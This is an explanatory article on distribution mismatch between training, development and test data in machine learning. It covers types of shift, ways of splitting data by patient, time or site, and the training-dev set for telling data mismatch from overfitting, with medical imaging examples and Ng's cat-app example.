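# Distribution Mismatch Between Training, Development and Test Data

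## Training, development and test data, and what can differ between them

Distribution mismatch is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people use it on. The models discussed here predict a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from an X-ray or the name of an object from a photograph. They learn from labeled examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters, until their predictions fit the labels. Developers then check the model on examples they held back from training. If those examples came from the same hospital or camera as the training examples, a good score on them is weak evidence that the model will work well at another hospital or with another camera.

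IAIA-BL, a Duke University model for reading mammograms, performed much worse on images from elsewhere than on images from Duke. It classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply outlined), indistinct or spiculated (spiky, and commonly a sign of invasive cancer). It was trained on 516 images of lesions at Duke and reached an AUC of 0.95 on 78 other Duke images. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) ran the unchanged model on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells software for reading mammograms. The AUC was 0.63 on Emory's images and 0.70 on iCAD's.

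Two models with other designs, trained on the same Duke images, dropped about as much (from 0.92 and 0.95 at Duke to 0.65 and 0.68 at Emory), so the problem is unlikely to be specific to IAIA-BL. The samples are small, with 103 images from Emory. The 95% confidence interval at Emory is 0.51 to 0.75, which is still well below the Duke interval of 0.91 to 1.00.

Emory's images may be harder to read, and a study of heart sounds shows how to check that kind of explanation. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained models on recordings of children's hearts. The best model had an AUC of 0.903 on held-out children and 0.727 on a collection of mostly adult recordings from other devices. When they trained the same design on the mostly adult collection, it scored only 0.677 on the children's recordings, compared with 0.903 for the model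 trained on children. The children's recordings were therefore hard for a model trained on other data, but not hard in themselves.

### What each set is for

Most projects divide their labelled examples into three sets. The model learns its parameters from the training set. Developers use the development set, or dev set, to compare models, settings or stopping points and keep whichever does best. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new examples. If they use the test set to choose between models, it becomes another dev set. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, advise against reusing test data during development because this makes the estimate unrealistic.

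Many machine-learning researchers call the dev set the "validation set", and *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) calls it the "tune set". In medicine, "validation" also means a test of the finished model. Internal validation uses held-out data from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation uses data from other hospitals. IAIA-BL scored 0.95 in internal validation, and 0.63 and 0.70 in external validation.

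Holding examples back guards against overfitting, which means doing better on the training examples than on new examples from the same distribution. A model with millions of parameters can fit details of its training images that do not recur in new ones, such as the noise in one scan. The gap between the training score and the held-out score measures how much the model has overfitted. Using more training data, choosing a simpler model or stopping training earlier usually narrows the gap.

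The phrase "from the same distribution" can be explained with an urn of tickets, each showing an input and its label. The distribution is how often each pair of input and label would come up over a long run of draws. The draws are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from the same urn and none affects another.

A random split divides the data a developer already has into training, development and test sets without regard to content, so the sets differ only by chance. If four-fifths of the images came from one make of scanner, about four-fifths of the images in each set will too. If a single radiologist supplied every label, the test labels will reflect that radiologist's habits as well. The split therefore meets the same-distribution condition whatever data the developer collected, so it cannot show whether those data resemble the world outside.

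The practice made sense at first because, as Ng (2018) recalls in *Machine Learning Yearning*, data were scarce and a team usually had one dataset from one source, so a random split usually satisfied the assumption. Even with a single source, though, a random split can break independence. Two X-rays of the same patient are nearly duplicates, and if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the test partly measures memorization. Zech and colleagues kept each patient's X-rays within one set wherever they had patient identifiers. That prevents the leak, but the test patients still come from the same hospitals as the training patients.

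Some vocabulary makes the remaining gap easier to state. A domain is one setting from which data come, such as a hospital, a camera or a year. The source is the distribution on which the model trained, and the target is the distribution on which it has to work. The model's error on the target then breaks up as follows:

error on target = error on training examples
+ (error on unseen source examples − error on training examples)
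+ (error on target examples − error on unseen source examples)

The upper bracket is overfitting. The lower one is data mismatch, the extra error that appears when the model moves from unseen source data to target data. A random split of source data measures the upper bracket and leaves the lower one blank. (An additional held-out set, the training-dev set, lets developers measure the two separately when their dev data come from the target.)

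The usual remedies for overfitting narrow the gap between a model's performance on its training examples and its performance on new data from the same distribution. Training minimises the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for example i, yᵢ is its true label and L is a penalty for the difference. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard argument that, as n grows, this average approaches the expected loss over the source distribution, from which the examples came. Ten times as many images from Duke would therefore give a more precise estimate of performance at Duke, but would not necessarily help at Emory.

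### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input, Y for the label and P(X, Y) for the joint distribution, the make-up of the urn. A distribution shift is any difference between the source's P(X, Y) and the target's. Probability theory allows two ways of taking the joint distribution apart:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the upper line, P(X) is how common each kind of input is, and P(Y|X) is how probable each label is given the input. In the lower line, P(Y) is how common each label is (for a disease, its prevalence), and P(X|Y) describes what inputs with each label look like.

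We can do little about a distribution shift without assuming that some part of the distribution stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme example in which the images stay the same, but from tomorrow everything previously labelled a cat is a dog and vice versa. Someone with only unlabelled images from after the change could not detect it. The common kinds of shift are in effect milder assumptions about which factor changes and which stays the same.

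Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not ("covariate" means an input variable). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when contrast and brightness are different but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.

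Covariate shift can do harm even though the relation to be learned, P(Y|X), is the same in the source and the target. A model that had captured this relation perfectly would carry over to the target. But a model too simple to capture it fully will mainly fit the inputs most common in the source, and that fit may be poor for the target. Castro and colleagues also warn that where the source has no examples, nothing guarantees how the model will extrapolate. According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the source's P(Y|X) has no unique value for inputs outside the source's range, so whether the relation changed for those inputs is ill-defined. If the source has no night images, for example, calling the move to night driving a covariate shift is an assumption that the source data cannot confirm.

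Label shift occurs when P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Butler and colleagues give the medical example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than at another but presents with identical symptoms at both. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each, whereas real photographs are spread far less evenly across categories.

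Label shift also alters P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule:

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

A faint shadow on a chest X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common. The right response to an ambiguous image therefore differs between the two hospitals, even though the disease looks the same in both. Prevalence has no effect only when the image determines the label with certainty, because a change in prevalence does not alter a probability of 0 or 1. Developers can correct for the change if they know or can estimate the new prevalence.

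Concept shift occurs when the same input calls for a different label, or for a different probability of a label, so that P(Y|X) changes for some reason beyond a change in how common the labels are. This can happen in medicine when the definition of a diagnosis changes. Butler and colleagues cite the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, so the same patient record may count as sepsis under one definition and not under the other. Differences in how annotators label photographs can cause a similar problem. *ObjectLab* (2023), a study of labelling errors, includes examples from COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with labelled objects, in which annotators marked SUVs as cars in some images and as trucks in others. Both labels occur within one dataset here, but if one team had labelled the training data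 using the first convention and another had labelled the test data using the second, a model could reproduce its training labels faithfully and still be marked wrong on every SUV in the test data.

Ng gives the example of predicting a house's price from its size. Prices are far higher in New York than in Detroit, so houses of the same size have very different prices in the two cities, and a developer who cares only about New York does better to leave out the Detroit data. Ng contrasts this with cat pictures from the internet and from a phone app. The pictures look different, but whether one shows a cat doesn't depend on its source, so one function from picture to label can work for both.

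Ng adds in a footnote that a developer could include the city as a second input, so that size and city together determine a consistent price. The kind of shift a project has therefore depends partly on what its developers chose to record. With size as the only input, the move from Detroit to New York is a concept shift. If the city is also an input, the relation between inputs and price is the same everywhere and only the mix of inputs differs, so the move is a covariate shift.

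Other authors classify shifts somewhat differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) counts conditional shift as a fourth kind. The term usually refers to a change in P(X|Y), as when a different scanner produces different images of the same disease. Such a change generally alters P(X) and may also alter P(Y|X). Tamang and colleagues use "semantic shift" for changes in P(Y|X), including the appearance of new categories, such as a fox shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs.

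Castro and colleagues suggest choosing the factorisation for a task by asking what causes what. If digitally editing the image before labelling could have changed the label, the image causes the label. This is true of a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan, and the concern there is a change in how people label, P(Y|X). Editing the image would not change a biopsy result. The disease causes both the result and the appearance of the image, so it is natural to ask about P(Y) and P(X|Y). IAIA-BL has one task of each type. A radiologist judges the margin of a mass from the image, while a pathologist determines whether the mass is malignant. The model's AUC for malignancy fell from 0.84 at Duke to 0.74 at Emory, with overlapping confidence intervals, a much smaller drop than for the margin task.

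### Where the differences come from

The formulas describe what changed in the data but not what caused the change. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a sepsis prediction model fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators treat this as covariate shift and reweight the training examples to match, but this helps little. The two hospitals turn out to use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements instead.

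The mammogram study illustrates real causes of mismatch. Moffett and colleagues went through their three datasets with a checklist from Castro and colleagues and found every item relevant. Emory's patients were generally younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. GE machines took 63 of the 78 Duke test images but none of the Emory images, which all came from Hologic machines and had also passed through proprietary software that adjusted their brightness and contrast.

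Labelling practice may matter as much as either. At Duke, one specialist labelled all the margins in both the training and test images, so the model was trained and tested on the same person's judgments. Several radiologists labelled the images at each of the other sites, and radiologists disagree moderately often about margins. Some of the fall from 0.95 to 0.63 may therefore reflect differences in labelling. Moffett and colleagues put more trust in their malignancy results for this reason, because biopsies determined those labels at all three sites.

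Case selection is a subtler cause of mismatch because it can distort a dataset even when source and target share one population. Castro and colleagues write the resulting training distribution as P(X, Y | S = 1), where S = 1 marks the cases included in the dataset. Doctors send a skin lesion for biopsy only if it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels has few of the plainly harmless lesions that are common in clinics. When selection depends on the image alone, P(Y|X) stays the same and the result resembles covariate shift. When it depends on the label alone, the result resembles label shift; iCAD assembled its collection for detecting cancer, and 447 of its 449 masses were malignant. Selection that depends on both can create associations between image and label that do not exist in the population.

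A start-up described in *Environment and Distribution Shift* lost a good deal of money this way. It was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy older men, so it recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other factors unrelated to the disease. A test set drawn at random from the same samples would have shown the same near-perfect accuracy.

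Any of these causes can arise over time. Traffic-camera lenses wear, and their pictures slowly degrade. Hospitals had no diagnosis code for COVID-19 until April 2020, as Butler and colleagues note, and recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on records from that winter would have learned a classification that was about to change.

These causes seldom occur alone, because patients, machines and staff all change together at a new site. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate-cancer model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly younger men, then used on ordinary clinical scans of an older population. Both the image quality and the anatomy change. If the training data mix the two settings, good scans go with younger, lower-risk men, and the model may learn to use image quality to predict cancer. Butler and colleagues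 judge such joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. They base this on experience and give no count, but the three mammogram collections fit it. When several kinds of shift occur together, correcting for only one may leave most of the mismatch in place. Moffett and colleagues could list five differences between their sites but could not determine how much each contributed to the loss of accuracy.

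### What a change in prevalence does to an alarm

Even a pure label shift, about the simplest change there is, can spoil a model that still works exactly as it did before. The arithmetic needs two measures of a diagnostic test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly leaves alone. Take an imaginary pneumonia model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and use it first where 34.2% of chest X-rays show pneumonia and then where 1.2% do. The prevalences are real ones, from two hospital systems in the study by Zech and colleagues. The share of alarms that are correct, which doctors call the positive predictive value, is

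(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

| Per 10,000 X-rays | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with pneumonia | 3,420 | 120 |
| Correct alarms | 2,736 | 96 |
| False alarms | 658 | 988 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 81% | 9% |
| Overall accuracy | 87% | 90% |

The model is the same at both sites, and the disease looks the same, but a doctor can take an alarm seriously only at the first. At the second, about ten alarms are false for every correct one, and doctors there would soon learn to ignore them.

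The usual summary figures would not reveal the problem, because overall accuracy improves and the AUC stays the same. As *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* explains, overall accuracy equals sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), so it rises as a disease becomes rarer whenever specificity is higher than sensitivity. The AUC compares one random positive with one random negative, so it does not depend on how many there are of each.

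The example follows the textbook convention of holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes but acknowledges that both can vary with prevalence. A clinic where a disease is rare may also see it at an earlier, milder stage, when it is harder to detect. If sensitivity at the second site fell to 60%, the share of alarms that are correct would drop again, to about 7%, and the shift would no longer be a pure label shift.

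## Splitting the data so that mismatch shows

Developers can see a mismatch in their scores only if some of the held-out data resemble the data people will give the model in use. The first step is therefore to write down whose inputs the model will handle, from which devices and places, and over what period. Developers then draw the dev and test sets from that target population before deciding what else to train on. Ng advises choosing dev and test sets that reflect the data a team expects to get in future and wants to do well on. A team whose app has no users yet can ask friends for phone photos and replace them with users' photos after launch. If it can get only web images, it can start with those, at the risk of building a system that fails on phone photos.

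### The cat app

Ng's main example is an app that finds cats in photos. The team has 10,000 labelled photos from users and 200,000 from the web. If it shuffles all 210,000 together before splitting, web photos make up 200,000/210,000, or 95.2%, of each set on average. (Ng's draft prints 97.6%, because it puts 205,000 in the numerator.) Suppose a model gets 2% of web photos and 12% of user photos wrong. Its expected error on the shuffled test set is

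0.952 × 2% + 0.048 × 12% ≈ 2.5%

Users would see nearly five times the error rate that the test reported.

The shuffled dev set can also lead the team to pick the wrong model, because one point of error on web photos counts for as much as 20 points on user photos. A rival model with 1.8% error on web photos and 15% on user photos would have an overall error of 2.43%, against the first model's 2.48%, so the team would choose it. Scoring the two kinds of photo separately would help, but a shuffled test set of 2,500 holds only about 119 user photos, so an error of 12% could be measured only to within about 6 percentage points. With 2,500 user photos, the margin would be 1.3 points.

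Ng recommends putting 5,000 user photos into the dev and test sets and training on the other 5,000 and all the web photos. The measured error of a model with the error rates above would then be 12%. The training set has 205,000 photos, the same number as after a shuffle that set aside 5,000, but only 5,000 come from users instead of about 9,760. The training and dev data also have different distributions, so the gap between their errors mixes overfitting with data mismatch (a training-dev set can separate the two). Ng accepts both drawbacks and would split the data for a voice-controlled navigation app the same way. Of 20,000 recordings of users speaking street addresses, half go into the dev and test sets, and half go into the training set with 500,000 clips about other subjects.

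The training set can be more mixed than the test set because photos from elsewhere can still teach a model what cats look like. Ng says this works if the same function from picture to label fits both sources. A small model may use some of its limited capacity on details peculiar to web photos, but Ng considers this a minor worry with a large neural network. Ng would leave out scanned historical documents because they contain nothing like a cat and would only waste computation.

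### When the dev and test sets differ from each other

Suppose the cat app has four markets, and the team puts photos from the US and India in the dev set and photos from China and everywhere else in the test set. The team will then tune the model for two markets and find out only at the end how well it works in the other two. If the model does well on the dev set and badly on the test set, Ng sees three possible explanations. The team may have overfitted the dev set by trying many models on it. The test photos may be harder, in which case the model may already be about as good as it can be. Or the test photos may just be different from the dev photos, in which case much of the tuning was wasted.

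These explanations call for different responses, and the two scores aren't enough to tell them apart. If both sets had included photos from all four markets, a large drop would have pointed to overfitting of the dev set, which Ng recommends fixing with more dev data. Some public benchmarks draw their dev and test sets from different distributions, which suits research on generalisation, but Ng warns that luck then has more influence on the results.

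### Splitting by patient

In the cat app each photo counts as a separate case, but medical datasets often hold many records from each patient. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise first deciding what will be new when the model is in use: a record, a patient, a device or a centre. All the data from each such unit then belong on the same side of the split. A diagnostic model will be used on new patients, so no data from its test patients should be used in training.

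Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, use four imaginary people to show how the split changes measured accuracy. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each contributes ten records of walking speed. If the developer splits the records at random, a model can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and it scores 100%. If the developer holds out whole people, the model gets the slow healthy walker and the fast patient wrong, and accuracy is about 50%.

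The same thing happened with real motion-sensor data from a phone that 30 people carried while walking, sitting, climbing stairs and so on. Saeb and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the activity. Splitting by record gave an error of about 2%, whether the data came from two people or thirty. Splitting by person gave an error of 27% with two people, which fell to about 7% with thirty. They then reviewed 62 papers on predicting clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, 28 of which had split by record. Where they could extract an error rate, the median was 5.6% for papers that split by record and 13% for papers that split by person. The tasks differed between papers, so the split may not account for the whole difference.

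Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared ways of splitting the data on the same tasks, training over 100,000 models on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. When they assigned short windows of each recording to the sets at random, three of their four network designs came close to 100% accuracy at detecting Parkinson's disease and at telling apart people with Alzheimer's disease, people with frontotemporal dementia and healthy people. When they split by person, the best median accuracy was 85.4% for Parkinson's and 58.1% for the three-way dementia task. One design fell from nearly 100% to 53.3% on Parkinson's, where guessing gives 50%. The drop was much smaller when the task was to tell which fist a person was moving or imagining moving. Everyone in that dataset used both fists, so recognising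 the person did not reveal the answer.

The effect can also be modest. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, compared patient-wise and image-wise splits of 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, covering three types of brain tumour. They kept the number of slices and the mix of tumours the same. Across four networks, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each tumour type) was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher with the image-wise split. For one network it rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, which cuts the apparent error by more than two-thirds. That network's average gap between confidence and accuracy also shrank from 3.2 points to 0.3, making its probabilities look more trustworthy.

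Li and Oluwadare could not establish that the networks were recognising patients. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training data either other slices from the test patients or slices from other people with the same types of tumour. Adding the test patients' own slices improved results by 0.2 to 5.9 points more than adding other people's, but only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Slices from one patient can also share scanner settings and a tumour location, and either could have helped. The cause hardly matters when choosing a split, because a new patient has no slices in the training data.

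Developers can inherit overlap between training and test data from a public dataset. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a brain-tumour collection that comes with its own test set, and traced 201 of the 1,600 test images to their original patients. For 192 of those, the training set contained another slice from the same patient.

Overlap can distort decisions as well as scores. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, studied the common practice of filling gaps in intensive-care records by carrying the last measured value forward. In sepsis forecasting, this raised the AUC by 0.163 when each patient's hours fell on both sides of the split, but by only 0.046 when whole patients were held out. Carried-forward values repeat from hour to hour and make a patient easier to recognise, so a team using the first split would have greatly overrated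 the method.

In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little objects that if each person's records form a distinct cluster, removing a person removes part of the pattern the model has to learn, so the low score from splitting by person may partly reflect underfitting. Saeb and colleagues reply that in real use, a diagnostic model won't have been trained on a new patient's records either. That seems right for diagnosis, but a test on very few people will understate what a model trained on many could do, as the fall from 27% to 7% suggests. Little also raises an objection that is harder to answer. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can use age to predict the disease, and splitting by person will not reveal it.

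If a model will track people whose history it already has, the same patients should appear in both the training and test data. The developer can train on each person's past and test on their future. In the sepsis task, Hendel found no inflation of test scores on average when training used only a patient's earlier hours, whose outcomes were already known.

### Splitting by time

A time split puts earlier data in the training set and later data in the test set, which matches how most models are used. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compared it with a random split for models that predict ad clicks. The random split gave an AUC about 0.014 higher than a test on the period right after training (0.746 against 0.732 for the simplest model). This inflation varied with the days chosen, so developers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. For the same reason,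 a single time split only measures performance on one later period, and the next may be easier or harder.

Splitting data by date can put records from the same unit in both the training and test sets. Hendel split several datasets at 80% of their time span and found that 95% of hard drives and 75% of home loans appeared on both sides. This overlap is fine for a company that wants to predict failures among drives it already monitors, but it makes the score too high for drives the company has yet to buy. Including the test drives' earlier records in training raised the AUC by about 0.04.

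When the test set is the latest data, taking the dev set from the period just before it keeps the model from learning from the data closest to the test period. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that choosing the dev set at random from all the data before the test period produced models that did better on later data, though the results were less stable. They also found that a dev set from before the training period worked nearly as well as one from after it, so their own split trains on the newest data available and keeps the dev set at a distance in time. This split roughly matched the random split's accuracy and was more stable. A random dev set can thus be useful for choosing a model, but its score poorly predicts performance on later data, so the final test should still use that data.

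### Splitting by site

Developers have to hold out a hospital's data to estimate how a model will do at a new hospital. Leave-one-site-out rotation does this for each site in turn, training on all the others and testing on the one left out, then averages the results. It is a form of cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every example serves as test data once. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation instead pools all the sites and divides the examples at random into k parts.

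Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, tested how accurately pooled and leave-one-source-out cross-validation predict a model's performance on a new source. They used 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources, some of which combined several hospitals. They set one source aside, made a prediction with each method using the other four, and then tested the model on the source they had set aside. They repeated this for all five sources and four types of model. Pooled cross-validation overestimated the AUC, averaged over diagnoses, by 0.04 to 0.11. With leave-one-source-out, the average error was between −0.03 and +0.004.

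Individual estimates from the rotation varied more from source to source for three of the four model types. Five sources give only five estimates, however many recordings they hold. The rotation can also be too pessimistic, because each round trains on one source fewer than the final model will have, which is a large loss when there are only two or three hospitals. Leinonen and colleagues consider the pooled method suitable when several hospitals build a model for their own use, because its future patients will come from those same hospitals.

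Rotation also requires every site to have both sick and healthy people. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, studied walking data from 133 people at three sites. One site had 49 people with Parkinson's disease and no healthy controls, another had 49 controls and no patients, and the third had 16 patients and 19 controls. Splitting by person gave an AUC of 0.882, but a model given only each person's site reached 0.955.

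Within the one site that had both patients and controls, the walking data gave an AUC of 0.668 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.84). A model trained on the other two sites scored 0.576 there (0.38 to 0.77). Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, but a sample of 35 people is too small to rule out a useful signal. The other two sites could not serve as test sets in turn, because the AUC compares patients with controls and each of those sites had only one group. Sifat and colleagues recommend counting the labels at each site before building anything, and testing a model whose only input is the site. Both checks take minutes and would have exposed this problem.

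| What the split holds out | What the score estimates | Main cost | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | New records from known patients | Little | When patients will be new |
| Patients | New patients at the same sites | Fewer independent cases | When sites differ, or site predicts diagnosis |
| The latest period | The near future in the same setting | Newest data unavailable for training | When known units recur but future ones will be new |
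| Sites | A new site like those collected | One site fewer to train on, and a wide spread | When sites are few, alike or have only one label |

Developers can combine these splits. For example, a model meant for next year's patients at new hospitals should be tested on later patients from hospitals absent from training. Ng's rule that the dev and test sets should match still applies at the level of hospitals, so each set should contain hospitals new to the model, drawn from the same wider group. Few projects have data from enough hospitals to do this.

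### Sharing out a small number of target examples

When target examples are scarce, they should go to testing first. Training can use data from other sources, as the cat app does, but only target examples can show how the model performs on the target. Ng reports that dev sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples are common, and estimates that 10,000 give a good chance of detecting an improvement from 90.0% to 90.1%. That estimate is optimistic, because even if the two models disagree on only 1% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.1 points, as large as the improvement itself. The relevant sample size is also the number of independent units, which may be smaller than the number of examples. Baygin and colleagues point out that 600 EEG windows from 30 people are still only 30 cases if the model is meant for new people.

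Tuning and testing on the same examples can inflate the test score. Del Pup and colleagues measured this in their EEG study by using the same held-out people both to decide when to stop training and to score the model. They compared this with nested cross-validation, in which an outer rotation sets aside test people and an inner one divides the rest into training and dev sets. Across the three tasks, each network had 30 groups of test people, and the nested median was higher than the shared-set score in only 4 to 9 of them, depending on the network. When they left out one person at a time, a larger network appeared best at detecting both diseases with the shared set, with a median accuracy of 100% on Parkinson's. With nesting, the smallest network scored best. Nested models train on slightly fewer people, which may explain a little of the drop.

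Nesting uses scarce data well but takes a lot of computing. Ten outer and ten inner rounds mean training 100 models for each design. For the 88 people in the dementia dataset, leaving out one person at a time at both levels means training 88 × 87, or 7,656, models for each design. Varoquaux, in the debate with Little, advises against leaving out single cases because one case is a poor measure of error. He prefers repeated splits with 10% to 20% of the data in each test set. With a large source dataset and a few hundred target examples, a simpler plan is to choose the settings using source data and keep nearly all the target examples for a single test.

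### What matched splits cannot show

In a matched split, the sets share a distribution, so their scores are comparable and a drop from one set to the next has few possible explanations. But because the split removes mismatch from the comparison, it can't show how mismatch affects the model. No split of the Duke mammograms could have revealed the model's poor results at Emory.

Most published scores for some tasks have this limitation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 18.8% of 213 studies included external validation. The mean AUC of the classification studies was 0.960, which mostly measures performance on data from the same collections as the training data.

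Holding out sites can reveal more, but only differences among the sites collected. Three of the five electrocardiogram sources were Chinese and supplied over 70% of the recordings, and the others were American and European. The rotation therefore gives no direct evidence about a clinic in Kenya or Brazil. Matching the dev and test sets to today's users has a similar limit, because next year's users may have different phones.

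Rearranging existing data cannot make up for a missing setting, and rules for choosing a model without target data rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the existing data. A small labelled sample from the new setting is often enough to test them. In the cat app, 200 labelled photos from real users would measure a true error of 12% to within about 4.5 points, which is enough to show that the 2.5% from the shuffled test was too low.

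## Telling data mismatch from overfitting

When the dev set comes from the target distribution and most of the training set does not, a rise in error between the two can have more than one cause. Suppose the cat app's model gets 1% of its training photos wrong and 10% of its dev photos. The dev photos are new to the model, and they come from phones, while nearly all the training photos come from the web. Two things have changed at once, as Ng points out in the lecture *bias and variance with mismatched data distributions*, so we can't tell from these two error rates how much each contributed to the 9-point rise. The model may have memorised its training photos, or it may do well on new web photos and fail on phone photos.

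### The training-dev set

A third error measurement separates overfitting from data mismatch. The team shuffles its training data and sets aside a portion as the training-dev set, which the model never trains on. Because this set has the same distribution as the training set, the rise from training error to training-dev error measures overfitting. The rise from training-dev error to dev error measures data mismatch.

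If the cat model's training-dev error is 9%, overfitting accounts for 8 of the 9 points between its training and dev error. If it is 1.5%, mismatch accounts for 8.5 of them. The training-dev set uses only a small share of the source data when those data are plentiful. In the app's case, 5,000 photos are under 3% of the 205,000 training photos. Ng says the set only has to be large enough to track progress, and that most of the advice on sizing a dev set also applies.

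### What to do about each pattern

Ng also compares the training error with the optimal error rate, the lowest error any system could achieve, which he estimates from human error on tasks people do well. For spotting cats, the optimal rate is close to 0%. A training error far above the optimal rate means the model is underfitting, or doing badly even on the examples it learned from. Ng calls this "avoidable bias" and calls overfitting "variance". The table gives four of his examples, all with an optimal error of about 0%. In the table, "regularisation" means any technique that limits how closely a model fits its training examples.

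| Training error | Training-dev error | Dev error | Problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | Overfitting | More source data, more regularisation |
| 10% | 11% | 12% | Underfitting | A larger model, better input features, less regularisation |
| 1% | 1.5% | 10% | Data mismatch | Find out how the dev examples differ, and look for training data like them |
| 10% | 11% | 20% | Underfitting and data mismatch | A larger model, then matching data |

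The diagnosis changes if the optimal error is higher. Ng imagines a speech task in which 14% of the clips are too noisy for anyone to understand. A training error of 15% could then fall by only one percentage point, so building a larger model would be wasted effort.

Regularisation and extra web photos do little to fix the 1/1.5/10 pattern because they act mainly on the half-point gap between training and training-dev error. Closing that gap completely would lower the dev error to about 9.5% if the mismatch stayed the same. The mismatch might also shrink a little. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that models' accuracy on source data is strongly correlated with their accuracy on shifted data, so a model that improves on web photos will often improve on phone photos too. But this model already gets 98.5% of new web photos right, so it has little room to improve on them, and too much regularisation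 would make it worse on both kinds of photo.

To diagnose mismatch, Ng recommends going through about 100 dev examples by hand. In one case he describes, a speech system fails because most dev clips come from inside cars and most training clips from quiet rooms. If the training data include some car clips, the team can check this explanation before collecting more. If the model does well on the car clips it trained on but badly on those in the training-dev set, that suggests more car data would help.

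Counting the errors also gives an upper limit on what each fix can achieve. If 61% of the cat app's errors are on blurry photos, solving blur can remove at most 61% of the errors. The team should also count blurry photos among the correct predictions, because if 60% of all user photos are blurry, blur is probably not causing the errors.

The fourth pattern calls for two remedies, and which to try first is a matter of judgement. Trying a larger model usually takes less effort than collecting data, and a model that cannot fit its training set is unlikely to do well on phone photos.

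### A harder target or a different one

A high dev error may also mean that the target examples are hard even for people. To check this, Ng uses a table that compares three kinds of error across the two distributions. The lecture's figures are for a voice-controlled car mirror system trained mainly on general speech.

| | General speech (source) | Speech in the car (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 4% | 6% |
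| Error on examples the model trained on | 7% | 6% |
| Error on examples the model did not train on | 10% | 6% |

The source column shows 3 points of underfitting and 3 of overfitting. The bottom row shows a mismatch of −4 points, because the model's error is lower on car speech than on general speech. To fill in the rest of the target column, the team has to ask people to transcribe some car clips, then add other car clips to the training set and measure the model's error on those. The added figures show that people find car speech harder than general speech, so the model's lower error on it doesn't mean it is easier. They also show that the model already does as well as people on car speech.

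In the 1/1.5/10 case, the same two figures show whether the user photos are harder than the web photos or just different. If people also get 9% of the user photos wrong, the photos are simply harder, and there is perhaps one point left to gain. Suppose instead that people get 0.5% wrong. If the model gets only 1% wrong on user photos it trained on, the photos are different but the model can learn them. If it still gets 9% wrong on those photos, the model is failing to fit them, possibly because it is too small, the user photos are too small a share of the training data to have much influence, or their labels are unreliable.

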